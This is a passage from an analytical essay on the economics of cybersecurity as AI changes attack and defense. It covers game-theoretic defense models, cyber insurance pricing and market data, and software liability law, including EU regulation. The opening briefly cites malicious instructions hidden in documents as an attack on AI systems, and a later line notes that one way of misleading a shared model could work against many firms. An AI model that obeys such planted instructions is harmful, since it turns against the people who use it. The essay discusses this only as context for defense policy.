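Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how fast a defender has to be for attackers to give up. They have in mind attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but their investment model could describe other software too. The defender and the attacker race to find a flaw. If the attacker wins, it profits for as long as it has access. The attacker gives up when

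(average time to find and fix a flaw) × (average time to end a break-in) ≤ c/(Br).

B is what the attacker earns per day of access, c is the cost of a unit of search effort, and r is the rate at which that effort finds flaws.

Suppose c/(Br) is 100 when we measure time in days. A defender that finds flaws in 20 days and ends break-ins in 5 is just fast enough, since 20 × 5 = 100. If AI cuts the attacker's search cost to a quarter, the limit drops to 25. The defender can keep up by doubling both speeds, to 10 days and 2.5 days. A defender that can speed up only one has to make it four times as fast.

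Deterring an attacker can cost a firm more than accepting some risk of a break-in. In an example with arbitrary units, speeding up discovery costs 1.5 per unit and speeding up repair costs 2. The firm minimizes its total expected cost, at 3.0, by spending about 1.4 and accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. Deterring the attacker would cost 3.4. If a break-in costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, the firm's choice has a combined expected cost of about 4.7, so deterrence would be better for society.

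If the price of faster discovery then falls from 1.5 to 1, the firm chooses deterrence in its own interest, and outsiders lose nothing. Here cheaper defense removes the gap between private and social spending, whereas in the Gordon–Loeb example the firm's risk always stays 1.4 times too high. The results differ because Majumdar and Chavan's attacker stops completely once defense is strong enough, so the firm cannot fully protect itself without also protecting everyone who depends on it. But cheaper attacks raise the level of defense needed to stop the attacker. If attack and defense become cheaper by the same proportion, a firm that found deterrence too expensive before will usually still find it so.

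When attacks are very cheap, the best defense may be to end break-ins faster. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, the attacker's costs were an eighth of their usual level, and the defender did best by putting all its extra money into ending break-ins. Compared with a defender that could only improve discovery, this cut the expected time with an intruder inside from 0.79 to 0.30 units and total costs from 6.57 to 4.10.

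This advice depends on the attacker earning money steadily. It works against an intruder who spies on a company for months, but does much less against one who copies every file in the first ten minutes. The PaperCut attacker took over a whole school network in seven minutes.

Majumdar and Chavan also give a computer-checked proof about complete protection. Suppose a system is open to N attacks, and in each round of testing the defender has at least a chance ε of finding any given one. If repairs work and later updates never undo them, the defender will have blocked every attack with probability at least 1 − x after ln(N/x)/ε rounds. With 10,000 attacks and a 5 percent chance per week of finding each one, it takes 277 weeks, or more than five years, to reach a 99 percent probability of having blocked them all. If AI raises the weekly chance to 50 percent, it takes 28 weeks.

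Repairs that block a whole family of attacks help even more. If each test finds one of the 10,000 attacks at random, a defender who blocks them one at a time needs about 98,000 tests on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 520. But if new attacks keep appearing, the defender may eventually block each one but never have all of them blocked at once.

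### Protection that sends attackers elsewhere

An attacker who gives up on one firm may go to another. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, found that this gives each member of a network an additional reason to overinvest in security when the attacker chooses its target.

*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models an attacker who strikes the least protected of several identical targets. Suppose there are ten firms, each would lose €1 million if attacked, and full protection costs €200,000 per firm. No firm wants to be the weakest, so all ten buy full protection and spend €2 million in total. If none had bought any, the group would have lost only €1 million.

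Cheaper defense can solve this problem. If full protection costs €50,000 per firm, the ten firms spend €500,000 to prevent a €1 million loss, and the group comes out ahead. Cheaper attacks also change the calculation, because an attacker with enough AI agents to strike all ten firms at once doesn't need to choose, so protecting one firm no longer sends the attacker to another. Without protection, the group would lose €10 million, so protecting every firm would be worthwhile even at the original total of €2 million.

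This kind of overinvestment therefore depends on attackers being able to handle only a few victims. The PaperCut attacker broke into hundreds of organizations but took full control of only 12 networks. If automation has removed the limit on how many organizations attackers can break into, but not on how many they can extort, a firm that keeps intruders out may still be diverting the extortionist to another firm.

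Firms also hold one another's secrets, which pushes them toward spending too little on security. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models firms that keep copies of each other's documents and an attacker who steals everything one firm holds. In a long ring of firms, where each document passes from neighbor to neighbor with probability p at each step, a breach exposes (1 + p)/(1 − p) documents on average, or about 1.2 if p is 10 percent and 3 if it is 50 percent. Each firm cares only about its own document, so all of them spend too little if the attacker picks a firm at random. If the attacker picks the most rewarding target, they spend too much when sharing is rare and too little when it is common.

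Bono suggests that firms may spend too much on private defenses that mostly redirect attackers and, at the same time, too little on sharing evidence of attacks with other firms, because each firm gets only a small part of the benefit of sharing. This is a conjecture, since Bono's formal model has a single defender and the paper does not derive the result for many. It is plausible, and if it is right, putting all of a budget increase into private defenses could make matters worse.

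### How to tell which model is right

These models disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the balance can refer to the damage done, the difficulty of an attack or how much each side spends, and doubts that asking which side the balance favors overall is useful. More specific predictions are easier to test.

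| Model | Prediction if attack and defense both improve | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon–Loeb example | Risk holds steady at firms that already spend, and rises at those that spent nothing | Breach rates, grouped by earlier spending |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Attackers gain zero-days at first, then lose them | Flaws in a fixed program that an attacker's AI can find and defenders have missed |
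| Bono | Defenses lose effectiveness as attackers adapt, and shared evidence limits the damage | Detection rates before and after a tool becomes common |
| Ebel and Mitra | Attackers try harder, then stop once defenses are good enough | Attempts against systems with different levels of protection |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Attackers stop if discovery and repair are fast enough together | Time to find flaws, time to end break-ins, and attempts |

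Researchers could test for deterrence by putting hundreds of decoy company networks online that differ only in how well they are protected, and counting the attempts against each. If attempts first rise with better protection and then stop, Ebel and Mitra are right about how attackers behave. A steady decline would better fit attackers who check quickly and move on. Decoys would miss attackers who research their victims carefully, because a fake company has no real customers or revenue.

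Testing for erosion requires comparing similar defenses that differ in how many people use them. A security vendor could give one new detection method to a few randomly chosen customers and a similar one to everyone else. If the widely used method loses effectiveness much faster, attackers are adapting to it, as Bono assumes. If both lose effectiveness at the same rate, attackers have more likely changed their methods in general.

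Diversion is harder to detect because the extra attacks fall on organizations that changed nothing. A government could test for it by paying to protect half of the schools in some regions and none in others. If the unprotected schools in the partly protected regions then suffered more attacks than schools in the other regions, the program would have diverted some attacks instead of preventing them. If they suffered fewer, protecting some schools would have made the whole region less attractive to attackers.

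Records of when defenders discover and patch flaws would help test the models that depend on speed. Cosandal and colleagues note that researchers can use these dates to estimate an organization's actual patching capacity without relying on what it says about its staff. Testing Majumdar and Chavan's condition would also require the dates when break-ins began and ended, which victims often do not know and rarely publish.

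Testing the Gordon–Loeb prediction requires the simplest data, but firms that spend more on security also tend to be larger and more attractive to attackers. A fair test would track the same firms over several years to see whose risk changed as AI improved. Because breaches at any one firm are rare, it would need records of both defenses and losses from thousands of firms.

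## Will insurance prices reward better security?

An insurer that pays for breaches has a reason to prevent them, and it sees the losses of thousands of clients, whereas most companies know little beyond their own. Cyber insurance typically covers a company's costs after an attack, such as restoring data, lost income and sometimes a ransom, along with claims by other people. Insurers could use it to improve security by inspecting applicants, charging riskier ones more, refusing those without basic protection, and paying for prevention when that costs less than the claims it avoids. Bruce Schneier predicted in 2001 that discounts would lead companies to replace insecure systems, according to Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*

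### When is a discount large enough?

Insurance starts by making the problem worse. A company whose insurer pays for breaches gains less from preventing them, which is moral hazard, and a discount has to make up for that. Suppose a control, meaning any protective measure, costs k a year and lowers the annual chance of a breach by Δ. A breach costs the insurer I, and it costs the company another U that the policy does not cover. An uninsured company should buy the control if Δ(I + U) > k. An insured company that gets a discount of d should buy it if

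d + ΔU > k.

If the insurer passes on everything it saves, d equals ΔI and the two conditions are the same. A perfectly fair discount therefore only restores the incentive that the policy removed.

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses data on more than 12,000 incidents. In that data, information firms have a 1.5 percent annual chance of a breach and a median loss of $170,000. The paper also cites an estimate that a $2,960 firewall cuts losses by 80 percent. If the policy covers the $170,000, the firewall saves the insurer an average of $2,040 a year. If a breach costs the company another $100,000 that the policy doesn't cover, the firewall saves the company an average of $1,200 a year, so the company needs a discount of at least $1,760 to justify buying one. An insurer that charges 1.5 times its expected claims would set the premium at $3,825, and the discount would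 have to be 46 percent of that. A 10 percent discount would be only about $380.

These numbers probably understate the firewall's value, because a few huge losses pull the average loss well above the median. If the average insured loss were $500,000, an uninsured company would buy the firewall without encouragement.

Insurance can do more than restore the old incentive if the company was already making a mistake, or if its security affects others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when they have one of these problems to correct and their efforts outweigh the moral hazard they create. In Kunreuther and Heal's example of two firms that can infect each other, neither buys protection at a price of 250 each, although they would be better off if both did. An insurer that covered both firms would expect to pay 560 in claims,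 so it could buy protection for both at 500 and come out ahead. If each firm had its own insurer, protecting one client while the other firm stayed unprotected would save only 180, less than the 250 it would cost.

Competition between insurers can therefore bring back the underinvestment that insurance might have corrected. The theoretical paper *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) concludes that insurers are unlikely to coordinate their clients' security spending and may even reduce the total.

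### What insurers cannot see

Böhme and Schwartz (2010) complained that no one had rigorously analyzed the high hopes for cyber insurance. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Modeling Cyber-Insurance*, their framework has three main elements: security that depends on other people's security, losses that hit many clients at once, and facts that only one side of the contract knows.

Hidden information can ruin an insurance market, as it does the used-car market in Akerlof's model. Suppose half of all applicants have a 0.5 percent chance of a $170,000 breach and the other half have a 3 percent chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $2,975 to cover expected claims. That is 3.5 times what the safer companies expect to lose, so many of them may not buy. If they all leave, the insurer has to charge the riskier companies at least $5,100 each.

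Asking applicants about their security helps only if they tell the truth. An insurer can check after a breach and refuse to pay a client that lied, but a client that lied and has no breach keeps the discount. With the numbers in the firewall example, the insurer could deter a lie worth $1,760 only by checking at least 69 percent of claims and refusing to pay every time it found a lie.

Woods and Moore found that insurers did little to reward better security with lower prices. They interviewed nine underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, in the Lloyd's of London market. One said of security discounts that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Nine interviews are a small sample, but the finding is consistent with an earlier study of 235 US regulatory filings, which found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas ignored security altogether.

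Competition for customers explains much of this. Brokers, who find insurance for companies, steered applicants toward the insurers that asked the fewest questions. They also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to negotiate for broad cover than for a cheaper policy with strict security conditions. Woods and Moore found that policies almost never withdrew cover from clients that had failed to install patches.

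They considered help after a breach to be insurers' main success. Insurers supply lawyers and investigators because these reduce the cost of a claim they already have to pay. They find it much harder to see the benefit of preventing an attack.

### What changed after the ransomware losses

Some of the underwriters hoped for a shortage of insurance that would let them demand more of clients, and ransomware soon caused one. Dyson (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong 2026), a study for international financial supervisors, reports that many insurers limited their ransomware cover and required stronger controls. These included a second proof of identity at login, software that watches each machine for intruders, and barriers between parts of a network.

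A requirement is a stronger incentive than a discount because a company that refuses can lose the whole policy. But a requirement gives companies no reason to do more than the minimum. In interviews with Currat and colleagues, insurers and others suggested that clients gain little from improving their security beyond a certain threshold.

In the largest markets, the number of claims per policy has since leveled off or fallen in some segments, although the average claim from large companies has grown. Currat and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better security among clients. Part of it could also come from insurers turning away the riskiest applicants, which reduces claims without making anyone safer.

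Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, tried to measure which security controls matter. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched companies' answers to several hundred questions with Marsh McLennan's claims records. Companies that used automated hardening, which is software that applies secure settings to every machine, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious one.

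These comparisons don't show how much risk the controls remove, because well-run companies are more likely to have them. Suppose hardening does nothing, and well-run companies have a 1 percent chance of an incident while others have an 8 percent chance. Suppose also that 90 percent of the companies that use hardening are well run, but only 20 percent of the companies that don't. The average risk would then be 1.7 percent with hardening and 6.6 percent without it, so hardening would seem to cut risk by about three quarters.

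An insurer can still use such a control to set prices, because it identifies safer clients. But a badly run company that installed it to get a discount would not become any safer. Woods and Moore compare these discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which persuade few people to enroll at a university.

### Why were prices still falling in October 2026?

In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold, especially since the release of Mythos, according to The News International (2026). That same week, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that cyber insurance prices were still falling. The table gives price changes from earlier in the year. The US and UK figures come from the broker Marsh, as reported by Dyson. The figure for Lockton, another broker, comes from SecurityBrief UK's *Cyber premiums fall but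 claims may fuel 2027 rebound* (2026). The figure for reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, comes from The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply* (2026).

| Type of cover | Price change |
|---|---|
| United States, first quarter of 2026 | Close to zero |
| Lockton's clients, average | −11% |
| United Kingdom, average | −7% |
| United Kingdom, midsize companies | −12% |
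| United Kingdom, revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion | −19% |
| Reinsurance against cyber catastrophes, January 2026 | −32% |

Insurers collected nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, about as much as in 2024. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, estimates that median annual losses from cyber incidents rose about fifteenfold in 15 years, or roughly 20 percent a year. Currat and colleagues cite an average ransomware claim of $269,000 at the insurer Coalition in 2025.

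Insurers judge a line of business by its combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a percentage of premiums. If the ratio is above 100 percent, the insurer loses money on that line before counting investment income. Suppose an insurer pays $45 in claims and $35 in expenses for every $100 of premiums, for a ratio of 80 percent. If it cuts prices by 10 percent, the ratio rises to 89 percent. If claims also grow by a fifth, the ratio reaches 99 percent.

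A tenfold rise in claims at the old prices would bring the ratio to 485 percent, and nothing like that has happened. A Marsh broker told Dyson that claims in Britain were "relatively benign", although an insurer in the same article reported more of them. If Dimon is right, most of the added risk either has not yet led to insurance claims or falls on companies unlike insurers' typical client.

There are four main explanations for the falling prices, and more than one may be true.

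- Surplus capital: investors and new insurers have brought in more money than there are clients to cover. This fits the plunge in reinsurance prices and the fierce competition for first-time buyers.
- Better-protected clients: IMA's *Cyber Markets in Focus* (2026), from a broker, says that companies' security has improved enough for insurers to consider the business profitable. The steadier number of claims supports this.
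- Slow data: insurers learn about losses late, because victims may take months to notice a breach. Claims from the PaperCut campaign, which began on the last day of August, could have had little effect on October's prices.
- Underpricing: insurers may be charging too little to cover losses they have not yet seen. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that further price cuts could push the combined ratio above 100 percent, and DUAL, an underwriting agency, expects some markets to approach that point by 2027.

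Surplus capital seems the best explanation for the size of the cuts. Better security can explain why insurers could afford them, but not why prices kept falling while loss ratios rose, a pattern that *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in September. S&P had forecast that premiums would rise 15 to 20 percent in 2026, according to *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns* (Insurance Business, 2026). So even specialists who expected losses to push prices up misjudged the timing.

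Some insurers do not believe that AI has changed much. Jim Williamson, head of the insurer Everest, said in June that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI" (Sclafane 2026, *Mythos Myths*).

Falling prices also weaken the reward for security. In Britain, insurers cut prices by an average of 19 percent for companies with £1 billion to £5 billion in revenue, whether or not those companies had improved their defenses. But Lockton reports that insurers increasingly distinguish between clients by the strength of their security controls, and it expects some clients with poor controls to pay more.

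### Can AI make risk easier to see?

Insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires, but many now also scan clients' systems from the Internet. Tom Draper of Coalition told Dyson that if attackers use advanced scanning, insurers need to do the same when they choose clients. Scanning is harder to fool than a questionnaire, and it can continue after the client buys the policy. PaperCut published its security advisory almost five days before the main attack began, so an insurer that scanned for PaperCut's software that day could have warned its clients in time. But an insurer can learn little from an outside scan about reused passwords or how easily an intruder could move through the network.

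A penetration test, in which a tester tries to break in with the company's permission, reveals more. Currat and colleagues cite prices of $20,000 to $120,000 for a traditional test and a prediction that automated ones will cost close to nothing. In the example with two kinds of applicant, no one would pay $20,000 to find out whether a premium should be $850 or $5,100. If a test cost $50, an insurer could test every applicant and offer the safer ones a price they would accept.

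Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose something similar for companies that use AI agents. They suggest setting prices partly by how well an agent performs in tests, because past losses are a poor guide to future ones when the technology changes every few months. Several of them work for a company that arranges such insurance. Their reasoning also applies to ordinary break-ins, since data on attacks by people may not predict attacks by AI well. Insurers would still need claims data to learn how much a bad test result raises the chance of a loss. They would also have to repeat the tests, because newer models may break into a network that withstood earlier ones.

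### Old flaws and AI exclusions

Insurers have also begun to tie policy terms to security. Currat and colleagues cite the insurer Chubb, which in 2022 described special terms for "neglected" software vulnerabilities. Such terms can, for example, reduce cover gradually as a flaw gets older.

Suppose a policy pays in full for a breach through a flaw whose patch is less than 90 days old, and half after that. If an old flaw on one server creates a 0.1 percent monthly chance of a $1 million loss, leaving it open costs the company an expected $500 a month. Installing a patch for $1,000 then pays for itself in two months. A factory that would lose $100,000 by stopping a production line to install the patch would still not do so under these terms. A company that does not know it has the flaw would not patch it either, and would still bear half the loss from a breach.

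Clients can be less sure that their insurance will cover losses involving AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of insurers' filings by Romanosky and Robinson, which RAND published in September 2026. The study found that some insurers exclude certain AI losses and a few explicitly cover them, but the largest share have policies that do not mention AI. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the exclusions yet.

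Many of these exclusions concern harm from a company's own use of AI, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, and appear in policies other than cyber insurance. Currat and colleagues found that most cyber policies did not exclude AI risks. But Phillips warns that a broadly worded exclusion could let an insurer reject a claim merely because an AI tool was involved. If attackers use AI routinely, such wording could remove much of a cyber policy's value.

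With an exclusion, the company at least knows that it will bear the loss, so it has a reason to prevent one. If the policy doesn't mention a risk, the company may expect payment for something the insurer never priced. Something similar happened with NotPetya in 2017, when about 85 percent of the insured losses came under property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. One insurer refused to pay on the ground that the attack was an act of war. In *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) suggest separating how a loss is caused from what it damages. For example, a property policy might cover the machines in a factory but leave open whether it covers damage that is done through software.

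### When one event strikes many clients

Ordinary insurance works because clients rarely suffer losses at the same time. If an insurer has 10,000 clients and each has an independent 1 percent annual chance of a breach, it can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost never more than 130. Suppose instead that half of each client's risk comes from a shared event, such as an attack through a program many of them use, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of such an event hitting half the clients. The average is still about 100 claims a year, but the insurer gets about 50 in 99 years out of 100 and about 5,000 in the other year.

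Such an insurer would look far more profitable than it was. It would have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without the shared event, and in each of those years it would pay only half the claims its prices needed to cover. The current profits of cyber insurers are therefore weak evidence that their prices are high enough.

An insurer can limit its exposure by choosing clients that depend on different suppliers. In *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) show how this protects an insurer against the failure of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the Internet. It protects insurers as a group less, because clients that one insurer turns away may go to another. Three providers account for more than 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and Trout and colleagues report that three AI companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments.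 If many companies use the same model, one method of misleading it could work against all of them.

AI could increase these shared losses by letting attackers exploit a common flaw everywhere at once, before most users have patched it. But simultaneous break-ins do not necessarily lead to many large claims. The PaperCut attacker, for example, took full control of very few of its victims' networks. That could change if attackers also automate the steps that follow a break-in.

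For ordinary breaches, AI may well improve insurers' ability to observe risk faster than it increases the correlation between losses, because insurers can already scan clients and repeat tests cheaply. The outlook for catastrophes seems worse, because even perfect knowledge of each client's own defenses would not change the 5,000 claims in the example unless the insurer also knew what its clients had in common. Some of those connections run through suppliers' own suppliers, which clients may not disclose and scans may not detect. Insurers can reduce the damage if they find a shared flaw before attackers do and clients act on the warning. If that cut the share of clients hit from half to a fifth, there would be about 2,000 claims instead of 5,000.

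### Who pays for the largest losses?

Insurers pass much of the risk to reinsurers, which received between half and three quarters of cyber premiums in 2022–24. Five reinsurers account for 62 percent of this business, so a single catastrophe could hurt many insurers that depend on them. Investors also take some risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value after a disaster, but Currat and colleagues describe this market as small and largely untested.

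Victims bear most of the cost of cyber incidents. By one estimate, insurance covers only about 1 percent of the world's cyber losses. The share is uncertain because estimates of total losses range from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, but $15 billion in premiums could not cover much more than 1 percent. Even an insured company's losses can exceed its policy limits. A large company may be able to buy at most around $750 million in coverage, while a 2024 attack cost the American health company UnitedHealth an estimated $2.87 billion. Many policies also exclude war, state-backed attacks, and failures of the electricity grid.

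A few governments share losses that private insurers will not take on, mostly through programs designed for terrorism. Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, and the German and Dutch programs also cover some nonphysical damage. The US program pays only if the government certifies an attack as terrorism. If a criminal gang shut down thousands of companies for money, the losses might not be covered by any of these programs.

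A broader government backstop could make large losses insurable, but it could also remove a reason to prevent them. Suppose a government promised to pay all losses above $10 billion from a single event. Insurers would have little reason to charge a client more for relying on the same supplier as everyone else, because sharing a supplier matters mainly in events the government would pay for. They would still have some reason to charge more if they bore a fifth of the losses above $10 billion. Currat and colleagues recommend that private insurers keep part of the risk and that governments support only companies that meet strong security standards. They warn that a bailout arranged after the event would weaken the incentive to take precautions. A government that has promised nothing may still find it hard to refuse a bailout.

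## Would legal liability raise spending on security?

Liability law lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from those responsible. If companies had to pay for the losses their weak security causes other people, they would have a reason to prevent those losses as well as their own. So far, though, the makers of insecure software have rarely had to pay.

### Why software makers have rarely paid

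The license that people accept when they install a program usually disclaims responsibility for defects or limits compensation to roughly what the customer paid. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, discusses court decisions that interpreted such licenses against users.

People who never agreed to a software license can still sue under tort law, which covers wrongful harm even where there is no contract. But most tort liability applies to harm in the physical world, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains, and it is often hard to prove that software caused such harm. Courts also tend to reject tort claims for purely financial losses, under what American lawyers call the economic loss rule. If an attack on a supplier's software leaves a factory without parts for a week, the factory's loss is purely financial.

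Claimants also have to prove carelessness, and lawyers have struggled to say what level of care a software developer owes. Claimants then have to prove that the flaw caused their loss, which is hard if the attacker may have used a stolen password instead or the customer may have left a patch uninstalled. A victim of identity theft may have had the same data stolen from several companies.

Lawsuits therefore tend to fall on the company that was breached. *Who Pays*, Surnow's analysis for the think tank CSIS, contrasts Equifax and the health company Change Healthcare, which were both sued for failing to protect people's data, with SolarWinds, which was not held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. Equifax's settlements came to between $575 million and $700 million, and it had to spend at least another $1 billion on security improvements.

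In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier argues that the network owner now bears the whole cost, and that the vendor, the attacker and the author of the attack tool should share the liability with the owner. According to The New Republic, the security expert Daniel Geer instead thinks users should bear the costs of the insecure code they use. Users decide whether to install a patch, but few can inspect or repair the code.

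Vendors can often prevent the harm much more cheaply than their customers can. In the earlier Firefox illustration, finding and fixing a flaw cost about $3,000. If 10,000 customers each spend $1,000 to test and install a patch for that flaw on one server, they spend $10 million in total. A vendor that catches the flaw before release saves its customers that money but has little reason to consider that saving.

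### When does a company owe a precaution?

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Most security measures only reduce the probability, so the company owes a precaution when

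B < (reduction in P) × L.

Suppose a breach would cause $10 million in total losses, and a precaution cuts the annual chance of one from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected loss falls by $200,000 a year. The company would have a legal duty to take the precaution if it cost $60,000 a year, but not if it cost $400,000.

Now suppose the company would bear $2 million of the loss and its customers would bear $8 million. Without liability, the company counts only its own expected saving of $40,000.

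| Annual cost of the precaution | Company's choice without liability | Company's choice if it must pay for negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Does without | Does without, and is not negligent |
| $60,000 | Does without | Buys it |
| $30,000 | Buys it | Buys it |

AI could therefore make liability more useful at first and less useful later. If better tools cut the price of the precaution from $400,000 to $60,000, it becomes worthwhile for society, but the company still won't buy it unless it faces liability. If the price then falls to $30,000, the company will buy it even without liability.

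Liability gives the company a reason to spend more only if customers can win in court. With the $60,000 precaution, the company expects to spend $80,000 a year, including $20,000 for its own losses. Without it, the company expects to lose $60,000 itself and cause its customers $240,000 in losses. It will buy the precaution if it expects to pay for more than $20,000 of their losses, or about 8 percent. So even a legal system that compensates few victims could change this decision. Hand's test would also require a precaution that costs $150,000, but the company would buy that one only if it expected to pay for more than about 46 percent of customers' losses.

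### Will cheap scanning become part of reasonable care?

Companies sued for negligence often argue that they did what others in their industry do. Judge Learned Hand limited this defense in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but few tug owners supplied them. Hand ruled that following an industry's custom does not prove reasonable care, because the entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available device.

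By the same reasoning, a software company could be negligent for not scanning its code with AI even if its competitors don't scan theirs. Plaintiffs in data breach lawsuits already make similar arguments. According to Fathom, they often accuse companies of failing to install firewalls or antivirus software, or of ignoring known vulnerabilities.

But most of the cost of this precaution comes after the $50 scan, in fixing what it finds. At $3,000 per fix, the $60,000 in the example would pay for about 20 fixes. The test should compare the full cost of scanning and fixing with the harm the fixes prevent.

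A court would also have to consider which tools the company could have used. According to Surnow, only about 200 organizations had access to Mythos even after Anthropic expanded access. A court could hardly fault a small vendor for not using a model it could not get. The vendor would have a much weaker excuse for ignoring tools on general sale.

Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* reports that no federal court has yet addressed a breach that exploited "vibecoded" software, which people create by describing what they want to an AI system. Companies may have to show that they took steps to reduce the risk.

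*On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) explains how the legal scholar James Dempsey sorts flaws into those that a vendor should have found and fixed, those that it could not reasonably have found, and those in between. Better tools will move flaws from the second group to the first. How quickly this happens will depend partly on whether vendors can also fix them cheaply.

### Strict liability, safe harbors and patching duties

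Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. In the example, a company that bought the $60,000 precaution would still face the remaining 1 percent risk of having to compensate customers, at an expected cost of $80,000 a year. It would still buy the precaution, because going without would cost it more.

Strict liability is less vulnerable to courts' mistakes about what counts as reasonable care. Suppose the precaution costs $250,000, which is more than it saves, but courts wrongly treat companies without it as negligent. Under negligence law, buying it would cost the company $270,000 a year, including its own expected losses, and going without would cost $300,000, so the company would buy it. Under strict liability, buying it would cost $350,000 and going without would still cost $300,000, so the company would rightly go without. The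 drawback of strict liability is that customers who expect full compensation may take less care to protect themselves. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) finds little sign of an emerging consensus on which approach is better.

A safe harbor protects companies from liability if they follow certain practices. Ohio's, adopted in 2018, gives companies a defense against some data breach lawsuits if their security program reasonably follows a recognized framework. According to Resilient Cyber, Dempsey would combine a safe harbor with a short list of things developers must do or avoid, because deciding what counts as reasonable care case by case would be too slow and complicated. This approach makes the law more predictable but gives companies little reason to do more than the law specifies, so the company in the example will go without the $60,000 precaution if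 the list omits it.

The law could also make vendors pay for patching. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security*, modeled three policies: making vendors compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks, making them pay some or all of users' patching costs, and requiring them to meet a government security standard. The table shows the results for the long run, when vendors have time to make their software more secure.

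| Policy | If zero-day attacks are rare | If zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise both security investment and social welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Government standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than sharing patching costs, unless those costs are high |

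In the short run, when vendors cannot yet change the software's security, making them pay for losses does not help. In their summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August and Tunca advise governments to avoid this policy for software whose users put one another at risk. They say welfare mostly falls, because vendors raise prices to limit the number of users they might have to compensate.

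Suppose a program costs $100, and the vendor would have to pay the average user $40 in compensation, so it raises the price to $140. A careful user who values the program at $120 and expects to lose only $10 to attacks would have bought it at $100. At $140, this user would not buy it, even though the vendor would now cover the $10 loss.

Sharing patching costs, for instance through a discount for prompt patching, instead encourages users to protect one another. In the model, this policy does better if automation makes patching cheap while zero-day attacks remain common, and a standard does better if defenders find most flaws first and zero-day attacks become rare. These conclusions come from a model rather than from observed policies, and AI could affect different kinds of software differently.

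### What European law now requires

The European Union has chosen a mixture of standards and strict liability. Its three main laws apply to different parties.

| Law | Who has duties | When it applies | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; most others from December 11, 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
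| Revised Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software, and some importers and sellers | Products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 | Compensation for people harmed by a defect |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | Countries had to adopt national laws by October 17, 2024 | Fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2 percent of turnover for "essential" organizations |

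The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of digital products to assess security risks, design their products accordingly and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also tell buyers when support will end. Buyers often can't tell how secure a product is, and this partly addresses that problem by letting them at least compare how long two cameras will get updates.

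Makers must also report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a maker has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available to send a final report. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC, confirms that this duty took effect on September 11.

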